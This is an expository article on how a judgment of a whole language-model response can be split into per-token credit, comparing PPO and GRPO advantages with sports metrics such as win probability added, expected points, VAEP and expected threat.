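# Splitting a judgment of a whole response into credit for its tokens and steps

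## What does it mean to give part of a response credit for a judgment of the whole?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a long process brought about its result. In language model training, people, or models that stand in for them, judge a complete response, usually by comparing it with another. Training then adjusts the model one token at a time, where a token is the unit of text the model produces at each step, often a word or part of one. A single judgment of perhaps a thousand tokens therefore has to be converted into a thousand numbers. Developers have several ways to do this, but it is less clear what the numbers mean and whether any of them should count as the tokens' shares of the judgment.

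### From comparisons to a score

Given a prompt $x$, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a special end marker. The prompt plus the part of the response written so far is a prefix. Seen as a rule that gives a probability to each next token after a prefix, the model is a policy, written $\pi$. The probability of a complete response $y$ with $T$ tokens is then a product with one factor per token:

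$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The judgments cover whole responses and do not score their parts separately. In the usual procedure, described by Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a labeler sees two responses to the same prompt and marks which is better, often on a five- or eight-point scale. Most training pipelines then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response was preferred. That response is not necessarily good, since both may contain errors. Labelers also have biases, and Lambert mentions that the opening of a response can influence their preference disproportionately. A judgment of the whole may therefore depend on one part, but the data do not record which part.

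To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which originated in matching players in games, as Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, points out. It gives each response a score $r$ and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

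If the scores are 2 and 1, the first response wins with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

A reward model is a network that computes $r$. Developers typically take a language model, attach a small linear layer to its internal state at the last token, and train it to minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. This loss constrains only the scores of complete responses. The network will also return a number for half a response, but its training doesn't specify what that number should measure.

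The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that people's preferences are transitive, that a single scalar determines them, that only score differences matter, and that judgments of different pairs are independent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these four assumptions and says that real data often violate them. If readers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no assignment of scores can reproduce that cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) takes this limitation as a reason to replace the model. It is also a problem for assigning credit, because the whole response then has no single score to divide among its parts.

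Sun argues that a reward model doesn't need the Bradley-Terry form, since it only has to rank responses correctly and any monotonic transformation of the true reward does that. A correct ranking is enough to pick the better of two responses, but it causes a problem when a score has to be divided among tokens. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 rank three responses the same way as 1, 4 and 9, but the totals to divide are different.

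### Prefixes, values and advantages

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions, has terms for describing unfinished responses. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines them formally. The state is everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition to the next state appends that token to the text.

Note that this transition is deterministic. A footballer who decides to shoot does not thereby decide where the ball goes, but a model that draws the token "not" gets, with certainty, the old prefix with "not" on the end. All the chance lies in which tokens the policy draws. (Chance from outside returns once a model calls tools or browses the web, because the replies it gets are not its own tokens.)

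The value function gives the expected final score $R$ from a prefix $s$ when a stated policy writes the rest:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R \mid s].$$

The advantage of a token is the value after that particular token minus the average value over the tokens the policy might have drawn. That average is just $V^{\pi}(s_t)$, the value of the prefix before the token. And since appending a token is deterministic and no reward arrives before the end, the advantage reduces to a subtraction:

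$$A^{\pi}(s_t, y_t) = V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi}(s_t),$$

with the actual score $R$ taking the place of $V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})$ at the last token. This is the textual counterpart of win probability added, the sports statistic that credits a play with the change in its team's chance of winning. The superscript matters. A policy that is good at recovering from mistakes will put a higher value on a flawed prefix than a policy that is not.

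### Why training needs a weight for every token

Policy-gradient methods, the standard reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, increase the expected score by following its gradient. The gradient of a response's log-probability appears in the derivation, and because the probability is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The update therefore has one term per token:

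$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $J$ for the expected score. The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more likely after prefix $s_t$, and the weight $\Psi_t$ determines how far to move in that direction or its opposite. The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, sets every $\Psi_t$ equal to $R$. Rafailov and colleagues see a contradiction in the usual practice of learning the reward as if the whole response were one action and then optimizing token by token.

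Two widely used algorithms choose the weights differently. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) share the same core objective for a response,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. The clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a narrow band around 1. What matters for credit is $A_t$. PPO trains a second network to estimate $V$ and combines its estimates by a formula called generalized advantage estimation:

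$$A_t^{\mathrm{PPO}} = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The reward $r_t$ is zero until the last token, apart from the penalty developers usually add for drifting from the starting model. The discount $\gamma$ is normally 1 for language models, and Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for $\lambda$.

GRPO has no value network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and compares each score with the rest of the group:

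$$A_{i,t}^{\mathrm{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The position $t$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so every token of a response gets the same weight. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method and sampled 64 responses per question. It dropped the value network because such a network is typically about as large as the policy and is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token gets a score.

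For example, a model might answer the prompt "Is 51 a prime number?" with three tokens: "Clearly", "not", and a full stop that ends the response. A grader gives 1 to an acceptable response and 0 to any other. In this example, half of the model's responses to the prompt earn a 1, whether or not they open with "Clearly". After "Clearly not", 90 percent earn a 1, and the rest fail because the model goes on to add a wrong explanation. This response ends before any explanation and earns a 1. In a group of four responses, two of which earn a 1, the mean and standard deviation of the grades are both 0.5.

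| Token | Value before | Value after | Change in value | PPO weight ($\lambda = 0.95$) | GRPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.47 | 1 |
| not | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 1 |
| . | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 |

The changes in value add up to 0.5, which is the final score minus the value of the bare prompt. The GRPO weights add up to 3, and would add up to 30 for a thirty-token response with the same score, so they don't divide the score among the tokens. PPO has a value for every prefix, but its weights equal the changes in value only when $\lambda = 0$. Here $\lambda$ is close to 1, which gives earlier tokens credit for later gains, so "Clearly" receives 0.47 even though it contributed nothing to the outcome.

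Does it matter that GRPO treats all tokens alike? Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove the uniformity as a theorem and call it a fundamental failure of credit assignment, since filler and the decisive step of an argument get the same reinforcement. But their derivation also contains the main reason why the method works at all. Subtracting from the weight any quantity $b(s_t)$ that depends only on the prefix leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because

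$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity to show that leaving rewards earned before a token out of its weight changes the variance of the gradient but not its expected value. The weights $R$, $R - V(s_t)$ and $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ therefore all produce the same update on average if the values are exact. Uniform credit within a response is noisy but unbiased. In the example, responses that open with "Clearly" succeed half the time, so over many samples the positive and negative weights on that token cancel.

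In practice, GRPO departs slightly from this ideal. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts, and dividing by response length gives tokens in short responses more weight than tokens in long ones. Neither treats tokens within the same response differently.

The noise becomes a bigger problem as responses grow. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, Zhang (2026) estimates that a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem takes roughly 500 tokens. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on a 2025 competition, and agents that use tools routinely pass 100,000. Zhang considers a single weight per response workable for the single-response cases but increasingly uninformative for agents. The survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, of which 56 propose ways of assigning credit. Much of this work needs only a less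 noisy signal, which is a more modest aim than measuring what each token actually contributed. Success at reducing noise is therefore not evidence that the resulting numbers are true shares.

### Three things that go by the name of credit

Researchers may use a token's "credit" to mean its contribution to the final judgment, measured by how far the token moved the expected judgment, given some policy for finishing the response. They may also mean its local quality, which is what a careful reader would think of the step itself. Or they may mean its usefulness as a training signal, which depends on whether multiplying the token's gradient by the credit leads to a better model.

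A step's contribution can differ from its local quality, even in ordinary cases. Suppose a model makes an arithmetic slip, catches it on the next line, and answers correctly. The slip is an error, but if the model nearly always catches such slips, it barely lowered the expected score. Conversely, a valid substitution can lower the expected score if it leads to an integral that the model cannot solve. Lambert draws this distinction for process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a response, noting that their labels record whether a step is correct, not necessarily whether the model is on the right path.

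A token's training weight also doesn't always match its local quality. *EP-GRPO* (2026) analyzed standard GRPO and found that incorrect tokens in otherwise correct responses often received positive advantages, and correct tokens in failed responses often received negative ones. The paper counts this as poor credit assignment, which it plainly is if the weights are supposed to grade the tokens. If the weights only have to average out to the right update, we should expect these mismatches from a uniform weight, and the complaint is again about noise.

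A token can contribute a great deal to the verdict on a response and still be a bad thing to learn from in a single sample. *EP-GRPO* perturbed tokens in a trained model's correct solutions to 2,460 mathematics problems. Perturbing tokens where the model had been uncertain cut accuracy more than 3.5 times as much as perturbing tokens where it had been confident, which suggests that the uncertain positions decide the outcome. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) nevertheless recommends giving uncertain positions less weight in failed responses, because one sampled token is a poor guide to what the model should have done there.

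Zhang warns against reducing such quantities to one unspecified number called credit. The warning is needed because, by the baseline identity, very different sets of weights produce the same average update. Good training results with one set of weights therefore cannot show that those weights measure contribution.

### Four questions about a split

The question of whether a preference between complete responses can be validly divided among prefixes, steps and tokens is therefore four questions, and answering one does little to answer the others.

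1. Does a split exist? The changes in value in the example add up to 0.5, so some division is available once one has fixed a score and a policy for finishing the response. Whether a bare preference supplies either is another matter.
2. Is it unique? Giving each of the three tokens a third of 0.5 adds up just as well. Something has to favor one division over the other, and it could be the preference data, a principle of fairness, or mere convention.
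3. Can it be estimated? The 0.9 after "Clearly not" is an assumption. For a real response someone has to obtain thousands of such values, from sampled completions or from a trained network, and the differences between neighboring values may be smaller than the errors in them.
4. Is it safe to train on? Once credit becomes a reward, training pushes the model toward whatever earns more of it, and a number that described the old model's responses well may describe the new model's badly.

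## How do sports analysts divide a game's result among its plays?

Sports analysts have worked on a similar problem for more than fifty years. A baseball game consists of dozens of confrontations between a batter and a pitcher, but the league standings record only which team won. Traditional statistics count a home run the same whether it wins the game or comes when the game is already lost. Two brothers, the retired Air Force colonel Eldon Mills and the mathematician Harlan Mills, wanted to measure how much each play helped a team win, and they calculated this for every batter and pitcher in the 1969 season.

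### Nearly 8,000 situations

In *Player Win Averages*, Mills and Mills (1970) distinguish what happens on a play from when it happens. By their count, about 20 things can happen, such as a single, a walk or a strikeout. The "when" is one of nearly 8,000 combinations of inning, score, outs and runners on base. The brothers needed the chance of winning from each combination.

The analysts used about 155,000 recorded baseball plays to calculate how often each situation led to each possible next one, such as how often a runner on first reaches third when the batter singles. A computer then used these frequencies to simulate thousands of games from every situation, and they took the share of games a team won as its chance of winning from there. Each team starts the game with a 50 percent chance. An out by the first batter raises the home team's chance to about 50.2 percent, while a double raises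 the visitors' chance to about 55.9 percent.

Analysts calculate these figures by assuming that average players finish the game. Similarly, the value of a prefix depends on the continuation policy, which is the policy assumed to finish the response.

To score a play, the brothers subtracted the team's chance of winning before it from the chance after it. Their favorite example is Bobby Thomson's home run, which won the 1951 National League pennant for the New York Giants. The Giants trailed by two runs in the bottom of the ninth inning, with one out and two runners on base. When Mills and Mills simulated that situation, the home team won 264 games out of 1,000, so Thomson raised his team's chance from 26.4 percent to 100. On their scale, a game starts at 0 and ends at +1,000 for a home win or −1,000 for a visitors' win, so each percentage point is worth 20 points. Thomson therefore earned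 1,472 Win Points, and Ralph Branca, who threw the pitch, received 1,472 Loss Points. On every play, the Win Points one player earns equal the Loss Points an opponent receives.

At the end of the season the brothers divided each player's Win Points by the sum of his Win and Loss Points. Willie McCovey led the National League with .677, where .500 is average. But this ratio no longer divides up credit, since a player with 20 Win Points and 10 Loss Points has the same average as a player with 20,000 and 10,000.

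Palmer (2016) recounts in *Player Win Averages (1946-2015)* that the idea did not catch on at the time. The brothers had sent their unpublished 1970 results to Palmer, a baseball statistician, who wrote his own program in the 1970s. It started with two outs in the last half of the ninth, where little can still happen, and worked backwards to the beginning of the game, which avoided the noise of simulation. A thousand simulated games leave a margin of error of about three percentage points, fifteen times the effect of that first-inning out. Palmer also kept the sum of the points instead of the ratio, which is essentially what analysts now call win probability added (WPA).

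If $W(s)$ is a team's chance of winning from situation $s$, a play that takes the game from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ earns

$$\mathrm{WPA}_t = W(s_{t+1}) - W(s_t).$$

In the sum over a whole game, every intermediate probability appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the final value minus the initial value remains. For the winner, this is $1 - 0.5$. Palmer counts 1,000 points to a win, so the winning team always nets 500, but the makeup of that total varies. In a badly pitched game, the winners' batters might earn 900 points and the losers' batters 400, while in a balanced game the winners' batting and pitching might contribute 250 each.

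Baseball-Reference's *Win Expectancy (WE) and Run Expectancy (RE) Stats* gives a more ordinary example than Thomson's. The home team is two runs behind in the third inning, with one out and runners on first and third. An average team wins from there 40 percent of the time. A triple scores both runners, tying the game and raising that chance to 61 percent. The batter gains the difference, 0.21, and the pitcher loses the same amount. The runners and fielders get nothing, although Baseball-Reference says they surely deserve some of the credit. Subtracting the win chances divides the game's result among its plays, but dividing a play's credit among the people involved requires a separate rule.

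### A game with known probabilities

Win probabilities in real sports are estimates, and their errors can be large. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025) therefore invented a game simple enough that they could compute its true win probabilities, which they describe in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*. In random walk football, the ball starts in the middle of a field $L$ yardlines long. Each play moves it one yardline toward either end with equal probability. When it reaches an end, the team attacking that end scores one point and the ball returns to midfield. After a fixed number of plays, the team with more points wins, and a coin flip settles a tie.

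Let $n$ be the number of plays left, $x$ the ball's distance from the line where a team scores, and $s$ that team's lead. With no plays left, the team's win probability is 1 if it leads, 1/2 if the score is level and 0 if it trails. Every earlier value is the average of the two that can follow it:

$$W_n(x, s) = \tfrac{1}{2} W_{n-1}(x-1, s) + \tfrac{1}{2} W_{n-1}(x+1, s),$$

except that a touchdown changes $s$ by one and puts the ball back at midfield.

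On a field of length 4, with the score tied, two plays left and the ball at midfield, the win probability is 0.50 by symmetry. If the team advances one yardline, it has one play left and needs one more step to score. Half the time it takes that step and wins, and half the time the ball goes back to midfield and a coin flip decides the game, so the win probability is $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 0.75$. If the team then scores, the win probability rises to 1.00, so each of the two plays earns 0.25.

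The same two plays earn different amounts when the score is different:

| Lead before the plays | Win probability at midfield | After the advance | After the touchdown | Credit for the advance | Credit for the touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| +1 | 0.875 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0 |
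| +2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

If the team starts with a two-point lead, none of its plays can earn credit, because the opponents cannot catch up in two plays. If it leads by one point, the touchdown earns no credit because the short advance before it has already put the opponents out of reach. If it starts one point behind, scoring only ties the game. The coin flip, which no player influences, then moves its win probability up or down by 0.5, more than both plays together.

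### Leverage

Analysts call the amount at stake in a situation its leverage, measured as the average size of the change in win probability from the next play. At midfield in the example, leverage is 0.25 when the score is tied, 0.125 when either team leads by one and 0 when either leads by two. In baseball, where a play can end in many ways, analysts multiply the size of each possible change by how often it occurs and add up the results. Palmer and the analyst Tom Tango arrived at this measure independently. Baseball-Reference scales it so that the average is 1, and the most tense situations reach about 10.

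Leverage can change a player's total greatly. In Palmer's tables, Mariano Rivera, a relief pitcher whose team used him at the end of close games, has 54.8 wins above average when the calculation uses win probability, but 35.5 when it uses runs and ignores the score and inning. His average leverage was nearly double that of a typical starting pitcher. Rivera had to pitch well to turn that leverage into wins, but he didn't choose when to pitch.

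According to The Hardball Times' *10 Lessons I Have Learned about Win Probability Added*, the most common complaint about WPA is that once a game is over, it shouldn't matter when each run scored. In a tied game with two outs, a single that scores a runner from second is worth 0.09 WPA in the bottom of the first inning and 0.39 in the bottom of the ninth, even though the run decides a 1–0 game in either case.

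The complaint is right about the final score. But WPA values a play by what was known when it happened, and after a first-inning run the other team still has eight innings to score. The credit that the early single doesn't get goes largely to the later outs that protect the lead, and the winners' total is 0.5 either way. So the disagreement is about whether a play's credit should depend on the chances of winning at the time or on how much the play turned out to matter.

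### Replacing the win with a nearer goal

Because of leverage, most plays in a lopsided game get almost no credit, however good they are. A season also has few wins to learn from. Many analysts therefore keep the subtraction but replace the win with an outcome that comes sooner.

Baseball analysts can also credit plays toward a nearer goal than winning, which is scoring runs in the current inning. Run expectancy is the average number of further runs a team scores in an inning from each of the 24 combinations of outs and runners on base. A play earns the runs that score on it, plus the run expectancy afterwards, minus the run expectancy before. The Hardball Times calculates this with figures from the 1992 American League. With nobody out, a runner on second was worth 1.095 runs and a runner on first 0.853, so a single that scored the runner from second earned $1 + 0.853 - 1.095 = 0.758$ runs.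 With two outs, the same single earned $1 + 0.211 - 0.293 = 0.918$ runs, because the runner would otherwise probably have been left on base. The calculation doesn't use the score or the inning, so the game-tying triple that earned 0.21 of a win earns about 1.76 runs, the same as it would in a rout.

Expected points are the equivalent in American football, where a team has four attempts, called downs, to gain ten yards. Yurko, Ventura and Horowitz (2018) explain in *nflWAR* that yards alone don't measure a play's value, because three yards are worth more on third down with two to go than with seven to go. Carter and Machol, in 1971, estimated expected points by averaging the next points scored after past plays with a similar down, distance and field position. The economist David Romer, in 2006, applied this kind of valuation to the decision whether to kick on fourth down. Instead of averaging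 past plays, Yurko and colleagues fit a regression that estimates the probability of each type of next score. In every version, a play earns the expected points after it minus the expected points before it.

Such averages can suffer from selection bias, because better teams reach good positions more often. They also mislead late in a game, when a team with a big lead will give up points to run down the clock. This looks like bad play in expected points, even though it makes the team more likely to win. Yurko and colleagues deal with the problem by feeding expected points into a second model that estimates win probability.

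Basketball doesn't come in neat separate plays, so Cervone, D'Amour and colleagues (2014), in *A Multiresolution Stochastic Process Model for Predicting Basketball Possession Outcomes*, valued every moment of a possession. Their data gave the position of each player and the ball 25 times a second. Expected possession value is

$$\nu_t = \mathbb{E}[X \mid \mathcal{F}_t],$$

where $X$ is the number of points the possession will produce and $\mathcal{F}_t$ is everything observed up to time $t$. They followed one Miami Heat possession from 2013. It began at around 1.0 points and rose to 1.34 as Norris Cole drove at the basket. Cole didn't shoot, and as he dribbled past, the value fell to 0.77. A pass to Rashard Lewis brought it back to 1.00. LeBron James eventually broke through the defense and attempted a layup, which took the value to 1.62, and he scored two points.

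The pass to Lewis earned 0.23 points for restoring the possession's value to where it had started. A similar pass made before Cole's drive might have earned nothing, because this kind of credit always depends on how good or bad the situation was just before the play.

Cervone and colleagues also require the estimates to be consistent over time, so the current value must equal the average of the values that might come next. Random walk football meets this requirement by construction, but a regression that maps each moment separately to an outcome may not. Its estimates could drift up or down because of the model itself, and players would be credited for the change.

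### Ten actions of soccer

Soccer has the opposite problem from basketball, since hardly anything in it leads to a score. One response is to value the ball's location. Soccermatics' *Expected Threat* traces the name expected threat to a 2018 blog post by Karun Singh, though American Soccer Analysis' *Goals Added and The Great Possession Shift* mentions similar work by Sarah Rudd almost a decade before its own model. The method lays a grid over the pitch and gives each zone $z$ the value

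$$\mathrm{xT}(z) = s_z\,\mathrm{xG}(z) + m_z \sum_{z'} T_{z \to z'}\,\mathrm{xT}(z').$$

Here $s_z$ is the probability that a player in zone $z$ shoots, $\mathrm{xG}(z)$ is the probability that the shot goes in, $m_z$ is the probability that the player moves the ball instead, and $T_{z \to z'}$ is the probability that a moved ball goes to zone $z'$. In *Valuing On-the-Ball Actions in Soccer*, Van Roy, Robberechts and colleagues (2020) solve the equation by setting every value to zero and then applying the equation repeatedly. After $i$ rounds, $\mathrm{xT}(z)$ is the probability of scoring within the next $i$ actions. On their grid of 16 by 12 zones, the values settled after six rounds. A pass receives the value of its end zone minus the value of its starting zone. Tackles receive no credit, and neither do dribbles past a defender within a single zone.

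Soccer also has a version of expected possession value. As *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) explains, it uses the positions of all the players, including those without the ball. That requires tracking data, which many leagues don't have.

VAEP, short for Valuing Actions by Estimating Probabilities, needs only a record of what players did with the ball. Decroos, Bransen and colleagues (2019), in *Actions Speak Louder than Goals*, define the value of action $a_i$ for the team that performs it as

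$$V(a_i) = \big[P_{\text{scores}}(S_i) - P_{\text{scores}}(S_{i-1})\big] - \big[P_{\text{concedes}}(S_i) - P_{\text{concedes}}(S_{i-1})\big].$$

$S_i$ is the state of the game after the action, and the two probabilities are the team's chances of scoring and of conceding within the next ten actions. Two classifiers estimate them from the last three actions and the current score.

The paper's example is Barcelona's last goal in a 3–0 win at Real Madrid in December 2017. Three passes at the start of the attack earned 0.00, −0.01 and 0.01. Lionel Messi then dribbled past a defender, which raised the chance of scoring from 0.03 to 0.08, and passed backwards to a teammate in a better position, which raised it to 0.17. Aleix Vidal scored and received the remaining 0.83. If he had missed, he would have received −0.17. The method gave the backward pass 0.09 even though the pass moved the ball away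 from the goal, which expected threat can't easily do.

Decroos and colleagues chose a window of ten actions from domain knowledge and preliminary experiments, arguing that most actions have only a temporary influence. *A Universal Dense Football Event Representation Based on TabTransformer* (2026) still uses the same number. With a short window, the classifiers don't have to find the faint connection between a throw-in and a goal half an hour later. Goals are already a sparse signal, at about 2.7 in the 2,000 actions of a match, and the team with the ball scores within the window in only 1.5 percent of game states (Jesse, Tom and colleagues, *Our thoughts on American Soccer Analysis' g+ metric*, 2020). The window also continues after a change of possession, so a risky pass across midfield can lose value because the opponents might intercept it and score, a danger that expected threat leaves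 out.

The drawback is that the model ignores anything beyond the tenth action. Since the window moves forward with each action, the cutoff alone can create credit. Suppose a goal is certain to come exactly eleven actions from now. Its probability within the window is 0. After one more action, however routine, it is 1, and that action gets all the credit. Real predictions are never so certain, so the effect will usually be much smaller, but it is the sort of drift that Cervone and colleagues wanted to rule out.

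The window also separates an action's value from its effect on winning. Barcelona already led 2–0 in the 93rd minute, so Vidal's shot can hardly have raised their chance of winning. *Forecasting Events in Soccer Matches Through Language* (2024) revalued the attack in expected match points, with three for a win and one for a draw, and put no limit on the window. The shot's value came closer to what one would expect from VAEP when the calculation assumed a 0–0 score.

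A rival metric called goals added estimates the chances of scoring and conceding over the next two possessions instead of the next ten actions. Muller, in *what are goals added*, gives the example of a long pass by Seattle's Nicolás Lodeiro. The pass raised Seattle's chance of scoring from 1.5 to 3.1 percent and lowered its chance of conceding from 1.3 to 1.0 percent. Goals added splits the net gain of 0.019 goals between the passer and the receiver, while the original VAEP gives it all to the passer.

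These choices can greatly change a player's ranking. Van Roy and colleagues rated the same Premier League season with expected threat and with VAEP, and Alexis Sánchez came 7th in one ranking and 106th in the other. They also split the season's data at random into two parts and rated each player on both. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.89 for expected threat and 0.25 for VAEP, in which a few goals can double or halve a defender's rating. Steadier ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, though. Expected threat is steady partly because it gives no credit for scoring.

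### The same home run at a different score

Baseball's best-known measures of a player's overall worth leave out the game situation, so a home run counts the same at 0–0 as at 10–0. Wins above replacement, or WAR, starts from the runs that a player's hits and other actions are worth on average, subtracts what a readily available substitute would have contributed, and converts the difference into wins at roughly ten runs per win. Bill James's win shares start instead from the team's actual wins. Each team gets three shares for every game it won, and a formula divides them among its players according to their season statistics.

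Palmer shows how much the two approaches can differ on one hit. A single with one out that sends a runner to third is worth about 0.06 wins if you ignore the game situation, but it could be worth about 0.20 in the bottom of the ninth with the score tied. Win shares add up to the team's wins by construction, and WPA adds up to the result of every game, yet they divide the credit differently, so checking whether the numbers add up doesn't help in choosing between them.

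WPA and WAR also use different baselines. An average player finishes the season with a WPA of about zero, but Yurko and colleagues point out that average performance is still valuable to a team that would otherwise have to use a substitute. Their football version of WAR, which compares players with replacements, can measure each play by win probability, so a replacement baseline can be combined with credit that depends on the game situation.

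The system Mills and Mills built scores what a player did in one season against what average players did in the same situations. They write that they are "really keeping track of" a player's "clutch ability", which sounds like a lasting trait, but the calculation doesn't address whether a player who does well one season will do so again the next. The Hardball Times advises readers to remember that WPA measures "the story and not the value", and considers it a poor way to rank players.

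The brothers' own examples fit that description better than their talk of ability does. In September 1969, Jim Hickman of the Chicago Cubs hit an eighth-inning home run that turned a 4–3 deficit into a 5–4 lead. Pittsburgh tied the game in the ninth and eventually won, but Hickman kept his points. A few days later Frank Howard, whom the brothers also rated an excellent clutch player, hit his 45th home run of the season in the ninth inning with his team six runs behind. That home run must have earned him very few points, and nobody could tell from the two scores which man was the better hitter.

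## What does win probability added give when it is applied to a response?

Baseball analysts can look up a team's chance of winning from the inning, the score, the outs and the runners on base. Doing the same for a half-written response requires a definition of winning. In preference learning, the obvious definition is that a response wins if a judge prefers it to another response to the same prompt. The win probability of a prefix is then the chance that the judge will prefer the finished response to the other one, if a stated policy writes the rest.

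### The judge, the comparison and the policy

Let $q(y)$ be the chance that the judge prefers the complete response $y$ to the comparison response $y'$. For a prefix $s$ and a continuation policy $\pi$,

$$W(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[q(y)\big].$$

The judge may be one person, a random member of a pool of labelers, or a reward model whose scores the Bradley-Terry formula converts into probabilities. With a reward model, $W$ is an average of probabilities, which can rank prefixes differently from an average of scores. Suppose the comparison response scores 0. One prefix leads to a score of 10 or −2 with equal chance, and another always leads to a score of 1. The first has the higher average score, 4 against 1, but wins 56 percent of the time, while the second wins 73 percent.

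The comparison response affects credit the way the current score does in a ball game. Against an equally good comparison, raising a response's score by one point raises its win probability from 0.50 to 0.73. Against a comparison that is already four points worse, the same improvement adds only 0.01. With a weak comparison, hardly any step earns credit, just as hardly any play does in a lopsided game.

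The continuation policy is usually the model that wrote the prefix, though a different policy could give the same prefix a different value.

With these three choices made, a token's credit is the change it makes:

$$c_t = W(s_{t+1}) - W(s_t).$$

### A joke in two parts

Suppose a model writes a joke whose setup can be plain or unusual. The ending can be plain or can match the unusual setup by referring to its odd detail. A judge compares the result with a fixed joke from another writer. The unusual setup with the matching ending wins 90 percent of the time, and the plain setup with the plain ending wins 50 percent. The other two combinations each win only 30 percent of the time, because the ending either ignores the odd detail or refers to one that isn't there.

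If the model chooses each part by a coin flip, the win probability is $(0.3 + 0.9)/2 = 0.6$ after the unusual setup and $(0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.4$ after the plain one. Before the model writes anything, it is 0.5.

| Setup | Ending | Credit for the setup | Credit for the ending | Win probability of the joke | Change if the judge prefers it | Change if the judge doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
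| Unusual | Plain | +0.1 | −0.3 | 0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Plain | Matching | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unusual | Matching | +0.1 | +0.3 | 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 |

So when the best joke wins, the unusual setup earns 0.1, the matching ending earns 0.3, and the favorable verdict accounts for the last 0.1. The setup and the ending are each several tokens long, and a segment's credit is the sum of its tokens' credits.

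The matching ending gets 0.3 after one setup and -0.1 after the other, so its credit depends on the setup as well as its own words. The unusual setup still gets 0.1 when a plain ending spoils it, much as Jim Hickman kept his points for a home run in a game his team lost.

### What the credits add up to

Write $x$ for the prompt and $T$ for the number of tokens, so that $s_1 = x$ and $s_{T+1}$ is the complete response. In the sum of the credits, the intermediate win probabilities cancel as they do in baseball, which leaves

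$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t = W(s_{T+1}) - W(x).$$

Let $Z$ be 1 if the judge prefers the response and 0 if not. Adding the final change, $Z - W(s_{T+1})$, gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t + \big(Z - W(s_{T+1})\big) = Z - W(x).$$

The credits and the judge's final change always add up to the verdict minus the starting win probability (the telescoping identity). This sum is 0.5 for a winning joke and −0.5 for a losing one.

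The identity is less of an achievement than it may look, because it holds for any function of prefixes as long as the last step makes up the difference, as Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*. The credits would still add up if each prefix were scored by its number of commas.

Win probability has a second property that a comma count lacks. At any prefix, the chance of winning is the average of the chances after each possible next token, weighted by how often the policy draws it:

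$$W(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, W(s, a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\big[W(s,a) - W(s)\big] = 0.$$

Each credit therefore averages to zero over the policy's own choices. In the joke, the setup gets a credit of +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The ending gets +0.3 or −0.3 after the unusual setup, and +0.1 or −0.1 after the plain one.

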